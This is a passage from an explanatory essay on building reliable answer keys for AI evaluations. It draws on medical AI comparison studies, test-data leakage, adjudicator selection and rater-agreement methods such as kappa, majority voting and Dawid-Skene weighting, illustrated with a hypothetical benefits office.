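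Physicians who rated the same pair of answers also agreed only modestly. Their ratings were within one step of each other on the five-step scale 74% to 77% of the time, but two people choosing steps at random would be that close 52% of the time. Kappa, a measure of agreement where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was between 0.23 and 0.38 on four dimensions and 0.09 on verifiability. Feng and colleagues call the four higher values "moderate to high", which seems generous. One physician's preference on one question is therefore weak evidence, and the average question had only 1.9 ratings. This doesn't undermine the overall ranking, since random disagreement tends to shrink a win difference towards zero and wouldn't create a consistent winner.

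### When the winner supplied the questions

OpenEvidence had a large part in a study in which its own product came first. It supplied the questions, helped develop the data collection plan, collected the data, emailed the surveys and paid the physicians who responded.

The study had serious safeguards against bias. None of its authors is affiliated with the company. They fixed the statistical analysis in advance, and the statistician ran it without knowing which system was which. The answers had identical formatting. About half of the physicians had no OpenEvidence account, and among them OpenEvidence's win difference on accuracy was still 22.6, compared with 33.8 among account holders. OpenEvidence also led when its answer was the shorter of the two. The questions, answers and ratings are public.

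These measures protect the ratings and the analysis much better than they protect the choice of questions. Readers can inspect the published questions, but not those that dropped out during the company's data collection. More importantly, even an honest sample from OpenEvidence's log contains only questions that doctors chose to bring to OpenEvidence, and the company has tuned its product for those users. Feng and colleagues acknowledge both points.

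They also had the physicians compare answers to 187 questions from HealthBench, OpenAI's earlier and more general health test. OpenEvidence led there too, but its lead on accuracy was smaller, at 14.1 points (interval 3.3 to 25.3). This result is useful because a competitor wrote the test. We would expect a smaller lead if the source of the questions gave OpenEvidence some advantage, although the two intervals overlap. The raters came from the same survey, so this comparison can't test whether the results depend on who chose to respond.

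The study makes a good case that doctors prefer OpenEvidence's answers when the questions are like the ones they send it. I would give it much less weight for other questions.

### The opposite ranking

General-purpose models performed best in a study by Vishwanath and colleagues at NYU Langone, a New York hospital system. *Generalist Versus Specialist* (Spichak, 2026) reports that the study appeared on 12 June 2026, four days before OpenEvidence began emailing its surveys. The *Peer Review File* (2026) shows that the study originally relied on two public tests, exam questions from MedQA and conversations from HealthBench, with an OpenAI model marking the HealthBench answers. A reviewer objected that the general-purpose models might have trained on the test questions and that no doctor had judged the answers.

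In response, the team sampled 100 queries that clinicians had sent to the hospital's private GPT service and removed identifying details. Twelve physicians, who didn't know which system had produced which answer, scored the answers of six systems from 1 to 4 on correctness, completeness, safety and clarity. Three physicians rated each answer, for a total of 1,800 ratings. Among the general-purpose models, Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 3.62, GPT-5.2 3.54 and Claude Opus 4.6 3.52. Google's AI Overview, the summary that appears above search results, averaged 3.27. Among the clinical tools, OpenEvidence averaged 3.24 and UpToDate Expert AI 3.17. All 12 physicians ranked the three general-purpose models above the two clinical tools.

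Agreement on individual answers was low here as well. Krippendorff's alpha, which like kappa is 0 for chance-level agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was between 0.10 and 0.20, though 89% to 95% of ratings were within one point of each other. The systems didn't differ significantly in harmful content or invented facts.

This study also has a disputed conflict of interest. OpenEvidence says the researchers had asked for access to its system to power a competing in-house product, and that the paper appeared after the company declined. The senior researcher, Eric Oermann, told Spichak that the team had disclosed its relevant interests as the rules required.

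The two studies differ in too many ways to attribute the reversal to one cause. Both tested Gemini 3.1 Pro, but they used different versions of GPT and Claude. One study used 149 physicians matched by specialty, while the other used 12 with no known matching. They also presented the answers differently. Vishwanath and colleagues copied the clinical tools' answers from their websites and deliberately kept the formatting, and OpenEvidence's lowest score was for clarity, at 2.84. Feng and colleagues obtained OpenEvidence's answers directly from its software and displayed all four systems' answers in the same style.

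The source of the questions may partly explain the results. Each study drew its questions from one service's log, and the kind of system behind that service won. Adam Rodman, a physician and one of the senior researchers on NOHARM, told Spichak that he uses OpenEvidence for simple lookups such as a drug dose and takes tricky cases to a general-purpose model. If many doctors do the same, both logs contain real questions, but neither represents everything doctors want to ask. An office comparing two assistants should therefore draw its cases from enquiries that arrived before either assistant was in use, or from both assistants' logs.

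### Keeping cases out of training data

The obvious next step would be to run both sets of systems on both sets of questions, but Feng and colleagues couldn't because the New York questions aren't public. UpToDate's makers also complained that nobody could reproduce the sample. But privacy made the questions valuable, since no model could have learned them from the web. Real-POCQi is public, so anyone can check it, but any model trained after its release may have seen the questions and the physicians' ratings.

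Wu and colleagues compromised by publishing some NOHARM cases and withholding others. Models' scores on the two parts had a correlation of 0.95. To find out what leakage would look like, they gave one model the public cases in its prompt and trained another on them. Both became nearly perfect on the public cases but not on the private ones, and no system in the main evaluation showed that pattern. Comparing the scores is a good way to detect memorised public cases, but it would not reveal a leak of the private cases, because scores on both parts would then rise together.

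Testing can leak the cases, because the tester has to send each one to the system's developer. Wu and colleagues asked the makers of the clinical tools for connections that retained no data. The benefits office should put the same condition in its contract. It should also remove the test cases from its past enquiries before the supplier uses those to improve the assistant, because the score is misleading if the assistant has already seen the answers. It can leave similar enquiries in. The supplier will have thousands of near-copies of any test case from the payment-date web form, but next month's enquiries will resemble them too, so the assistant will have the same advantage in service.

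Replacing the cases regularly also helps. LiveClin takes its cases from recent publications and renews them twice a year. In a pilot study, GPT-5 scored as high as 45.0% on older cases and nearly ten points lower on cases published after its training data ended. Wang and colleagues attribute such drops to two causes: the older cases may have been in the training data, and the model's medical knowledge may be out of date for the newer ones. The first would inflate the older score and the second would mean the model really is worse at current medicine, but the drop alone can't separate the two.

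### The date on which an answer is correct

In one of the published Real-POCQi questions, a doctor asks whether giving a pneumococcal vaccine to certain patients more than five years after their last dose fits current recommendations. Physicians rated answers to the question within weeks of when it was asked, so everyone had roughly the same recommendations in mind. Anyone who reuses it in 2028 will have to check whether the recommendations have changed.

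Rules on benefits change on known dates, so the right answer to a request can depend on when it was sent. Suppose the income limit rose from 1,450 to 1,500 on 1 April. A woman earning 1,480 who writes on 20 March doesn't qualify yet, and the best reply is that she should apply again in April. If the office runs the test in May and the assistant looks up the current guidance, it will say that she qualifies, and its answer will be marked wrong against the answer key.

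The office can tell the assistant to answer as of 20 March and give it the guidance from that day. This preserves the real enquiry, including the complication that a change was coming. Or it can move the enquiry to May and have a caseworker decide it again under the new limit, which is closer to the assistant's work in service but loses that complication. In either case, the answer key needs the version of the rules, the date of the enquiry and the date when someone last confirmed the answer. The office can then find every answer that depends on a rule when that rule changes.

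De-identification can destroy this information. HIPAA's list of identifiers includes every date relating to a patient that is more precise than a year, and a benefits office might reasonably remove dates too. The office could instead shift all the dates in a case by the same number of days, as long as none crosses a change in the rules. For the woman who wrote on 20 March, moving the dates two weeks later would turn a refusal into an approval.

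## Who is qualified to decide the correct answer?

The benefits office now has its test cases and needs a correct answer for each. *Data Annotation as Measurement* (2026), an interview study of people who run labelling projects, reports that their biggest decision in managing annotators was whether to use experts, cheaper workers hired online, AI models or some mixture. The right choice depends on what can establish the correct answer, so the office should work that out first.

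### What can settle an answer

Later events sometimes settle the correct answer. If the recorded answer says that a man's payment will arrive on Friday, the office can look up when it arrived. An outcome like this is the best ground truth for a question of fact because it doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. Outcomes are less useful for judging decisions. If the office refuses a woman a hardship payment and she gets through the month by borrowing from her sister, that doesn't make the refusal right. *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* (Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina, 2023) gives a medical example, in which a patient who never returns to the clinic may have recovered, or may have got worse and gone elsewhere.

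Outcomes also exist for only some cases, and, as with complaints, those cases aren't a random sample. For an eligibility decision, the nearest thing to an outcome is a tribunal ruling. *Personal Independence Payment* (Timms, 2025), a ministerial answer about the UK's main disability benefit, reports that claimants won 67% of appeals. But of 3.3 million initial decisions over five years, only 4% had reached a hearing, and tribunals had overturned 3%. The responsible department's statistics, DWP's *Personal Independence Payment* (2026), give the same 3% for a later period. Neither the 67% nor the 3% is the error rate for all decisions, because many people never appeal, even against a wrong refusal, and some overturned decisions were reasonable on the evidence the department had at the time.

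An authoritative text settles any question it answers outright. *Building a SNAP LLM eval* describes a test by Propel, a US company that makes software for people on SNAP, the national food benefit. One question asks for the maximum benefit for a single person, and a program checks whether the reply includes the published figure of $292. The rules also settle what the benefits office's income limit was in May, but they may not settle whether an ex-partner who still shares the flat belongs to the household.

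Propel's *Beyond Average* works through an invented case of this kind. Maria and her ex, Jordan, can't afford to leave their shared lease. They share a fridge but say they shop and cook separately, and Jordan has sometimes covered part of Maria's rent. Maria's income is low enough for SNAP only if Jordan's wages don't count. An AI model playing a legal aid attorney put 80% on Jordan being outside the household. Playing an eligibility worker, the same model put 50% on asking for more evidence. The case illustrates a question that the rule leaves open, but it isn't evidence of how often professionals disagree, because no real attorney or worker took part.

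For such questions the office can ask a panel of qualified people. They can catch one another's mistakes, and their answers show how far the profession agrees. But agreement doesn't establish that the answer is right, and a different panel might have chosen another. Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026), in *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, had 51 school students look for osteoarthritis in 50 knee x-rays, with and without an AI classifier's help. Measured against the x-rays' public labels, the students' accuracy was 60.4% without help and 65.3% with it. A radiologist and two trainees then regraded the images and found 23 of them indeterminate. On the other 27, accuracy rose only from 78.4% to 80.8%, a difference that could be due to chance.

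The classifier was trained on labels from the same public collection, so students who followed it may have gained marks for repeating its mistakes. The smaller number of images also made any benefit harder to detect. Baltay and colleagues don't claim that their panel was more accurate than the public labels, and its members often disagreed before conferring.

A single expert is the cheapest human option. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) says one careful person is enough for objective features but recommends several for subjective ones. For example, one caseworker can reliably copy the amount from a payslip, but their answer on whether a pattern of overtime counts as regular income is only one opinion.

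### Five AI tools in one hospital

Developers often rely on expert opinion because stronger evidence is expensive or doesn't exist. In *Is AI Ground Truth Really True?*, Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf (2021) studied how a large US hospital learned what this reliance meant for the AI tools it wanted to adopt. From January to November 2019, they observed 23 managers in the radiology department, most of them radiologists who still read scans. The researchers attended 31 meetings about AI tools, conducted 22 interviews and read more than 150 articles on AI in diagnosis.

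The managers chose five tools for local trials, largely because of their reported accuracy. The usual measure was the AUC, or area under the curve, which is the probability that a tool gives a randomly chosen case with the disease a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect tool scores 1. (The brain tumour tool had a comparable score for how closely its outlines overlapped with an expert's.)

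| Tool | Reported accuracy | Developers' answer key | Hospital's answer key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79 to 0.91 | One of four experts, with a neuroradiologist's approval | One senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
| Chest x-ray triage | 0.85 to 0.97 | Four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
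| Mammograms | 0.93 | Biopsy results | Mostly one radiologist |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Pathology, or a diagnosis after one year | Mostly one radiologist |

The hospital tested the five tools on its own scans, with its own radiologists supplying the correct answers, and all of them disappointed. One manager called the brain tool's outline "atrocious" because it included half the scalp and missed important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues list the developers' scores but not the hospital's, so a reader can't tell how far performance fell. In their 2023 article, they say a little more mildly that several of the tools did extremely poorly.

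Before the trials, the managers judged the developers' labels by the labellers' qualifications and years of experience. Afterwards, they asked how the labellers had reached their answers, and then how reliable their own radiologists were.

### Know-what and know-how

Lebovitz and colleagues explain the disappointment with a distinction from research on organisations between know-what and know-how. Know-what is knowledge an expert can write down, such as a diagnosis. Know-how is the practised skill of reaching that diagnosis, and experts can't put all of it into words. An answer key usually contains only know-what.

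Bone age is the clearest example. A child's skeleton can be more or less mature than is typical for their age, and doctors use the difference to manage growth disorders. A radiologist compares a hand x-ray with the pictures in a medical atlas and picks the closest match. Radiologists use different atlases and methods, even within one hospital, and the same radiologist may read the same x-ray differently on another day. The tool's developers had three specialists assess each x-ray and recorded the average. The reported 0.989 was for matching the specialists' assessment to within 12 months.

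That average leaves out which atlas each specialist used, how they handled a hand that fell between two pictures, and how far apart their answers were. Suppose they put a girl's bone age at 9, 10 and 11 years, and the tool estimates 10. If a hospital's two radiologists use another atlas and say 11 and 11½, the tool is 15 months below their average, even though it matches its own answer key exactly. One manager wondered whether the hospital's standards were slightly different from those the tool was trained on. Another said of the department's own experts, "I have no idea how good we are."

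The benefits office has the same problem with payslips. A payslip for 1,600 seems to put the applicant over the monthly income limit of 1,500. An experienced caseworker notices that it covers five weeks, which works out at about 1,387 a month. Even a labeller with the same experience will record a refusal if given only the words "income 1,600".

This explanation is plausible for bone age, but it probably isn't the whole story. Each trial changed the scans as well as the answer key, so a tool may have failed because the hospital's patients or equipment were different. For the two breast tools, the hospital's key seems to have been weaker than the developers', since it relied mostly on one radiologist's opinion instead of biopsies or later diagnoses. Some of the tools' apparent errors may have been the radiologist's. (The 2023 article says that a panel of radiologists labelled the mammograms,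 so the source of those labels is unclear.)

The hospital still went ahead with three of the tools. Managers thought their current ways of measuring tumours and bone age were so unreliable that even a flawed tool might help. The chest tool only moved urgent scans up the queue, and radiologists would still make every diagnosis. Neither argument applied to the two breast tools, and their future remained unclear.

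All this concerns one hospital and the image classifiers of 2019, which have little in common with today's general-purpose models, but doubts about expert labels persist. For *This ground truth is muddy anyway* (2025), Högberg interviewed 15 researchers who develop medical AI in Denmark, Sweden and the Netherlands. One said that, in extreme cases, one hospital's diagnoses could be four times as accurate as another's, so the team preferred data from university hospitals. The same team trusted a woman's health five years after a mammogram more than the reading of the mammogram. These are developers' opinions, not measurements of their tools, but developers have little reason to exaggerate the problem.

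The doubts about expert labels apply mainly to cases where experts disagree. *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026) finds that this disagreement can make any system's score deceptively low, and even a human expert's. It recommends reporting results separately for cases with a firm consensus, where expert labels are a much better standard.

### Choosing the adjudicators

When neither an outcome nor a text settles a case, the office needs an adjudicator who has the authority to decide such cases in practice. General knowledge of the field isn't enough. Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, wrote 770 multiple-choice questions about California's version of SNAP. At least two people who had audited states' SNAP cases for errors verified each answer. The researchers then tested caseworkers from Los Angeles charities, who help people apply for many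 benefits but don't decide claims. Those who worked without AI averaged 49%, while guessing would have scored 20% to 25%.

The questions covered topics that agencies often get wrong, and the researchers asked the caseworkers not to look anything up, so the caseworkers presumably give their clients much more accurate answers than they gave in the study. But if one of them had written the answer key from memory, about half of it would have been wrong.

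An adjudicator should also be currently doing the work. Gosciak and colleagues point out that a US law passed in 2025 removed many refugees and other immigrants from SNAP, so their own answers may need updating. An auditor who retired before the change could confidently give the old answer. The adjudicator's work should also match the subject of the question, which is why Real-POCQi matched physicians to questions by specialty.

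Adjudicators need the same information as a real decision-maker. Managers at one hospital learned that the radiologists who labelled mammograms hadn't seen the patients' earlier scans. The developers wanted people and AI to judge the same image, which makes the comparison fair, but radiologists regard ignoring earlier scans as malpractice. An answer key should contain the right answer for the patient, so adjudicators should see the whole file even if the system doesn't.

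*When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree* (2026), a study of customer-service agents, gave its annotators the company's policy, the customer's circumstances, the full conversation and the results of the agent's actions. Reviewers of SNAP cases in Oregon also interview each household again, usually for about half an hour, according to *SNAP Quality Control Reviews*, a page on the state's website.

Independence is harder to define, but US law has a useful model. Federal regulations (eCFR) require a SNAP reviewer to withdraw if they have prior knowledge of the household or the decision. The USDA's 2010 edition defines prior knowledge as having taken part in the decision, discussed the case with staff who did, or known anyone involved. It also generally excludes local office staff from reviewing. Reviewers are therefore independent of the decision but not of the organisation, since they still work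 for the state.

The adjudicator should also have no stake in the system's maker and shouldn't see the system's answer before deciding. Gosciak and colleagues showed some caseworkers a chatbot's suggestions, including wrong ones selected for their plausibility. On easy questions, caseworkers were right 75% of the time without a suggestion and about 30% with a wrong one. An adjudicator who sees the system's answers could easily copy its mistakes into the answer key.

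Annotators can meet one condition and only partly meet the other. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, the annotators never saw the automated verdicts, but one of them managed AI products at the organisation behind the study. That person had no part in designing the method or the experiments, which helps, but may still have wanted their colleagues' project to succeed. The benefits office's own caseworkers are independent of the supplier, but they may share their office's habits, such as relying on its old leaflet. The office could ask a neighbouring office to supply one of the adjudicators.

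### Testing adjudicators on settled cases

Credentials are easy to check, so many projects use them to choose experts. *Eye of Judgement* (2025), which describes a test of Russian-speaking models, selected its experts for their education, professional experience and familiarity with language models. Such criteria are a reasonable way to find candidates, but they don't show which candidates will be accurate.

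In *Expert Status and Performance*, Burgman, McBride and colleagues (2011) tested whether experts' standing among their peers predicted their accuracy. They ran six workshops with 123 experts in fields such as medicine, ecology and animal health. The experts ranked themselves and one another, then estimated quantities whose true values the organisers knew. They largely agreed on who the best experts were, and their rankings generally followed experience. But none of the correlations between ranking and accuracy was statistically significant, either before or after the groups discussed their first answers.

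Reputation may still be some guide to accuracy. After discussion, higher-ranked experts did better in five of the six workshops. Each workshop had at most 25 people and ten questions, so a modest relationship would have been easy to miss. Burgman and colleagues also found that the group's average was at least about as accurate as its most highly regarded member, although they compared the group after discussion with the individual before it. Among the charity caseworkers, years of experience were also only weakly related to accuracy.

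The office can test its candidates. *SIQA* (2026), a project on the quality of scientific images, had each annotator score 30 images and accepted only the annotators whose rankings closely matched those of the senior annotators (a correlation above 0.8, where 1 is a perfect match). This selects people who agree with the seniors, which helps only if the seniors are right. The office should instead test candidates on cases they haven't seen, where the answer rests on something stronger than the seniors' judgment, such as a tribunal ruling or a rule with only one possible reading.

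Suppose the test has 30 such cases and requires 27 correct answers. A caseworker who is right 95% of the time will pass about 94% of the time, and one who is right 80% of the time will pass about 12% of the time. Most weak candidates will therefore fail, but the test can't separate the good from the very good. It also can't include the cases where judgment matters most, because those have no settled answers.

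### When experts are scarce

Expert time is expensive. One developer Högberg interviewed said that a neurologist could take a whole day to mark the regions of a single brain on scans. The benefits office can save its experts for the cases that need them. If 200 of its 400 test cases are routine, a trained clerk can check those against payment records and published opening hours. The other 200 would take 200 hours, or more than five weeks of one person's time, if two authorised caseworkers each spent half an hour on every case.

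An office that can't afford enough qualified adjudicators should reduce the number of cases before it lowers its standards for adjudicators. If the system is about 90% accurate, halving a simple random sample from 400 cases to 200 widens the margin of error from roughly three percentage points to four. Unqualified adjudicators who got a tenth of the answers wrong could shift the score by up to ten points.

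### What the people affected know

Professionals don't know everything about a case. *Personal Independence Payment*, a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament, gives the main reasons tribunals overturned disability benefit decisions in the first nine months of 2023. The main reason was convincing oral evidence in 11,800 cases and new written evidence in only 300. In another 17,500, the tribunal reached a different conclusion on substantially the same facts. A longer version of the table on the same site includes a warning that the data are unpublished and should be treated with caution. Even so, the figures suggest that tribunals often learn something important at a hearing that wasn't in the file.

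*The Consensus Trap* (2026), a review of research on labelling, cites a study in which people with direct experience of a subject labelled material about it more accurately than paid crowdworkers did. Crowdworkers may know nothing about the subject, so this doesn't show that claimants would apply the income rules better than caseworkers do. Claimants also have a stake in how the office decides their own cases.

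People who have been through a claim themselves are better placed to say which facts are missing. Before the caseworkers decide anything, the office could ask a few of these people, with no connection to the test cases, to read the anonymised versions. Someone who has worked irregular shifts would see that one payslip can't show a typical month's income, and the office could add the previous two payslips.

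## How are disagreements between qualified people settled?

Two authorised caseworkers can read the same file under the same rules and still give different answers. The answer key needs one recorded outcome for each test case, even if that outcome is "either answer is acceptable", so the benefits office needs a fixed procedure, called adjudication, for turning the separate answers into that outcome. Much of adjudication is keeping people from influencing one another before they have written anything down.

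### From guidelines to a recorded outcome

The office starts with written guidelines for recurring problems, such as a payslip that covers five weeks or an ex-partner who still lives in the flat. In a trial round, two caseworkers then separately decide perhaps 20 past enquiries that aren't in the test. Where they differ because the guidelines were vague, the office rewrites the guidelines.

Next, each caseworker decides every test case alone, writing down the answer, the rule and the facts behind it. They don't see each other's answers or the output of any AI system.

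Someone else then compares the two sets of answers. Comparing the reasons is also useful, because two caseworkers may both refuse a claim, one because of the claimant's income and the other because of a missing tenancy agreement. Those different reasons count as a disagreement if the assistant has to explain its refusals.

Disputed cases go to a third caseworker or to a discussion. A third caseworker should decide each case before reading the earlier answers. They should also get some cases on which the first two caseworkers agreed, mixed in unmarked. If the third caseworker overturns even two of 20 agreed answers, the office should check the rest.

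The office records the outcome and the reason for it but leaves the first answers unchanged. A caseworker who realises they misread a date can add a note. If they changed the answer itself, the file would show two people in agreement, and nobody could later work out how often they had differed.

### Measuring agreement with kappa

Suppose the two caseworkers have decided 100 eligibility cases:

| | Second says yes | Second says no | Total |
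|---|---|---|---|
| First says yes | 55 | 10 | 65 |
| First says no | 10 | 25 | 35 |
| Total | 65 | 35 | 100 |

They agree on 80 cases, but some of that agreement would occur even if they never opened the files. Two people who each say yes at random 65% of the time will both say yes in 0.65 × 0.65 = 42.25% of cases and both say no in 0.35 × 0.35 = 12.25%. Chance agreement is therefore 54.5%. Kappa is the share of the remaining 45.5 points that the caseworkers achieved:

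kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement) = (0.80 − 0.545) / (1 − 0.545) = 0.56

Kappa depends heavily on the mix of cases. Suppose nearly everyone in the sample qualifies, and the caseworkers both say yes on 78 cases, both say no on two, and disagree on 20, again split evenly. They still agree 80% of the time, but chance agreement is now 78.9% and kappa falls to 0.05. A low kappa on a one-sided sample doesn't necessarily mean the caseworkers are careless, so the office should publish the table along with the coefficient.

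The table can also show a one-sided pattern of disagreement that kappa does not reveal. If the first caseworker had said yes and the second no in all 20 disputed cases, kappa would be 0.58, almost the same as before. Slips would normally go in both directions, so 20 disagreements in one direction suggest that the two are applying different rules.

### Why agreement and correctness come apart

*Inconsistent Responsiveness Determination in Document Review* (Grossman and Cormack, 2012) describes a game in which eleven people, mostly well-known lawyers and judges, looked at 25 drawings of the letter T and picked out by eye those that were taller than they were wide. Height and width differed by more than 5% in every drawing, so they could have settled each one with a ruler.

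Two players picked the same single T and no others. They agreed 100% of the time and their kappa was 1, but each was right about only 17 of the 25 drawings because both had missed eight other tall ones. The best player was right about 24 and agreed with those two only 72% of the time. Judging the players by their agreement with one another would therefore have favored the two less accurate players.

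The game also shows that people can disagree widely about a question that has a definite answer. Low agreement may come from poor eyesight or haste, but when people decide under rules, it often comes from the rules. In a study of eye photographs discussed below, some specialists referred patients with deposits within two disc diameters of a point on the retina, while the protocol's limit was one disc diameter. (The disc is where the optic nerve enters the eye.) More training in spotting deposits wouldn't have resolved this disagreement. Once the specialists noticed the difference, they reassessed every photograph it might have affected. The office should do the same when a dispute exposes a gap in its guidelines.

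### Taking a vote

The simplest way to settle a dispute is to ask an odd number of people and take the majority answer. Suppose three caseworkers are each right on 90% of yes-or-no questions and their errors are independent. All three are right on 0.9³ = 72.9% of questions, and exactly two are right on 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 24.3%. The majority is therefore right on 97.2% of them.

The office can get the same result with less work. Two such caseworkers agree on 82% of cases, so a third needs to decide only the other 18%. That takes an average of 2.18 decisions per case instead of three.

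The gain depends on the three people making their errors independently. If all three learned the job from the old leaflet and all their errors come from it, they are wrong on the same 10% of cases. The majority is then right 90% of the time, the same as one of them alone.

Even a partly shared misreading removes much of the gain from majority voting. Suppose all three caseworkers misread the leaflet in the same way on 5% of cases, and each makes enough independent errors on the rest to bring their own accuracy down to 90%. The majority is then right 94.2% of the time. With five caseworkers it would be right 94.9% of the time, and adding more would never raise that above 95%.

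Voting also leaves out people's reasons. If one caseworker notices that a payslip covers five weeks and two others miss it, the one who read it properly is outvoted.

### Weighting the judges

A vote counts a careful judge and a careless one equally. Dawid and Skene (1979), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error‐Rates Using the EM Algorithm*, showed how to estimate each judge's error rates without knowing any of the correct answers. Their subject was errors in patient records. The method looks circular, because finding the reliable judges requires the answers and finding the answers requires the reliable judges, but a computer can work on both by turns. *DAiSEE* (2016), a collection of video clips labelled for boredom, confusion, engagement and frustration, used it in this way:

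1. Estimate the most likely correct answer to each case from everyone's labels.
2. Treat those answers as correct and calculate each judge's error rates.
3. Estimate the answers again, taking the error rates into account.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until a stopping rule is met, such as a fixed number of rounds.

The third step uses ordinary probability. For a yes-or-no question:

chance that the answer is yes ∝ share of cases that are yes × product of each judge's chance of answering as they did if the truth is yes

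The program does the same calculation for no and scales the two results so that they add up to 1. Suppose yes and no are equally common, and the program has estimated that Ana is right 95% of the time and that Ben and Carla are each right 70% of the time. Ana says yes and the other two say no. Ana's answer favours yes by 19 to 1, and each of the others favours no by 7 to 3. Multiplying the odds for yes gives 19 × 3/7 × 3/7, or about 3.5 to 1. The estimated chance of yes is therefore 78%, even though two of the three people said no.

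*Variance-Aware LLM Annotation for Strategy Research* (2026) recommends the method when judges have different patterns of error. It also describes an extension called GLAD, which accounts for how difficult each case is. In GLAD, the chance that a judge is right is 1 / (1 + e^(−αβ)), where α is the judge's ability and β is how easy the case is. A judge with an ability of 2 is right 88% of the time when β is 1, but only 55% of the time, little better than chance, when β is 0.1.

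Like a majority vote, the original method depends on people making errors independently, as *Learning From Crowdsourced Noisy Labels* (2024) explains. If Ben and Carla both rely on the old leaflet and Ana applies the current rules, the first step treats Ben and Carla's answer as the likely truth. The second step then counts Ana's correct answers as errors and reduces her weight, so the next round favours the leaflet's answer even more.

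Weighting is most useful when many people of mixed ability label thousands of items and nobody can review them all. With three people and 100 cases, the office would do better to read the caseworkers' reasons.

### One authority and a right of appeal

The office can also let one senior person make the final decision. The best-documented precedent comes from American litigation, where each side must hand over the documents that the other side's requests cover. Reviewers often disagree about which documents a request covers. NIST's Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), a series of tests for search systems, had to settle these disagreements before it could score participants.

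*Overview of the TREC 2009 Legal Track* (Hedin, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2009) describes a test in which eleven teams searched 569,034 emails from the energy company Enron for material relevant to seven requests in an invented lawsuit. Each request had one Topic Authority, a lawyer who alone defined what was relevant. The lawyer played the senior attorney who must certify to the court that a client's response is complete. Most teams could use up to 10 hours of the lawyer's time to ask what counted as relevant.

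Law students, lawyers and professional reviewers assessed a sample of 49,285 documents, using guidelines drawn largely from what the Topic Authorities had told the teams. The teams saw these first assessments and could appeal any of them with written reasons. The Topic Authority made the final ruling on each appeal.

A follow-up study, *Inconsistent Assessment of Responsiveness in E-Discovery* (Grossman and Cormack, 2011), reports that 2,976 documents, about 6% of the total, were appealed and that 89% of the appeals succeeded. Topic Authorities reversed 29% of the assessments that had marked a document as relevant, but only 2.6% of those that had marked one as not relevant.

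The design corrected only judgements that someone challenged, which was a weakness. For the request about contacts with financial analysts, one team appealed nothing and the other appealed few of its disagreements. Hedin and colleagues believe that many errors remained and that the scores for this request cannot support valid conclusions. For another request, the appeals exposed an assessor who had marked 64% of a batch as relevant, compared with an average of 9% in the other batches. The assessor may have been looking for documents relevant to any of the seven requests. The organisers discarded the whole batch.

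Teams that appealed a larger share of their disagreements also tended to improve their scores more, with a correlation of 0.86. Hedin and colleagues point out that this may be partly because teams that better understood the Topic Authority's view both searched and appealed better. Even so, the benefits office shouldn't rely on appeals from its supplier. A supplier will challenge wrong answers in the test set that lower its assistant's score, but has no reason to challenge those that its assistant repeats. The senior caseworker should rule on every disagreement between the first two, whether or not it affects anyone's score.

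### Slips and real differences of opinion

Grossman and Cormack judged up to 50 overturned documents from each category against the written guidelines, and found that most of the original assessments had been mistakes, not the reasonable differences of opinion they had expected. The Topic Authority was clearly right in nearly 90% of cases and clearly wrong in about 5%, and about 5% were arguable. In one case, a first-pass reviewer had marked an email as irrelevant although its writer planned to be "shredding" until 11am and the request asked for anything about shredding documents.

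Grossman had been one of the Topic Authorities, and Cormack's university had competed and had appealed about half of the appealed documents, so their figures may make the rulings look somewhat better than they were. But many of the errors are as plain as the one with the shredding email, and it seems safe to conclude that most of these disagreements were slips.

Grossman, the authority on her own request, also re-judged ten documents from it without seeing the earlier rulings. These were the documents on which Cormack had disagreed with her or found the answer arguable. She repeated her ruling on five, reversed it on three and called two arguable. Because these were the most doubtful documents in the sample, the result does not measure her general consistency. Still, a senior decider's ruling on a close case depends partly on the day they make it. The original procedure had no "arguable"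 option, so the answer key recorded all ten as simply relevant or not relevant.

### Discussion until everyone agrees

Discussion, unlike a vote, lets one person show the others something they missed. *Grader variability and the importance of reference standards* (Krause, Gulshan and colleagues, 2017) measured how much difference this makes. Three retina specialists graded photographs of the eye for diabetic retinopathy, a complication of diabetes that can cause blindness. They rated each image as none, mild, moderate, severe or proliferative. Each specialist first graded alone. They then reviewed every image on which their grades differed, partly in live sessions, until all three agreed.

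The discussions changed the majority's grade on 113 of the 1,813 gradable images, and 97 of those changes were to a more serious grade. The final consensus was that 210 images showed moderate disease or worse. Individual specialists had caught between 74% and 82% of them, and their majority vote had caught 88%. The vote missed 25, 22 of which it had graded as showing no disease.

The weighted kappa between the vote and the consensus, which penalises large differences in grade more than small ones, was still 0.91. Overall agreement could be this high even though the vote missed disease in some patients, because most of the photographs showed healthy eyes.

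A retina specialist also recorded why a separate panel of three ophthalmologists differed from the consensus on 193 images. In 69 cases the panel missed tiny bulges in the blood vessels, and in 39 the dispute was over whether a mark was an image flaw, such as dust on the lens. These reasons help explain why discussion worked, because others can see a bulge or a dust spot once someone points it out.

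The choice of method also affected how much the AI system seemed to improve. Its score for detecting moderate or worse disease, where 1 is perfect, rose from 0.952 to 0.986 when measured against the vote, and from 0.942 to 0.986 when measured against the consensus.

These results favour discussion, but they compare the vote with a consensus reached by the same three people, and no independent test established who was ill. A second panel might have settled on different grades, and Krause and colleagues suggest comparing panels as a next step. The specialists didn't discuss images on which they had all initially agreed, so any unanimous mistakes went uncorrected. Because they had to reach full consensus, readers can't tell from the final grades whether anyone gave way out of tiredness or deference.

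The benefits office can reduce that last risk by having the more junior caseworker speak first and by accepting "we still disagree" as a result. Discussion also takes the most expert time, because it occupies several experts at once. A reasonable compromise is to let a third caseworker settle disputes that the file or the rulebook plainly answers, and to keep discussion for the rest.

### When no single answer is right

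Some disputes remain because the question leaves out a date that the answer depends on, as with the income limit. Adding the date usually settles them. Disputes that continue after this check need to end in one of three ways.

The office can accept more than one answer to the same question. If the rules let a caseworker either approve a claim provisionally or ask for another payslip first, the answer key should list both, and the assistant should get credit for either.

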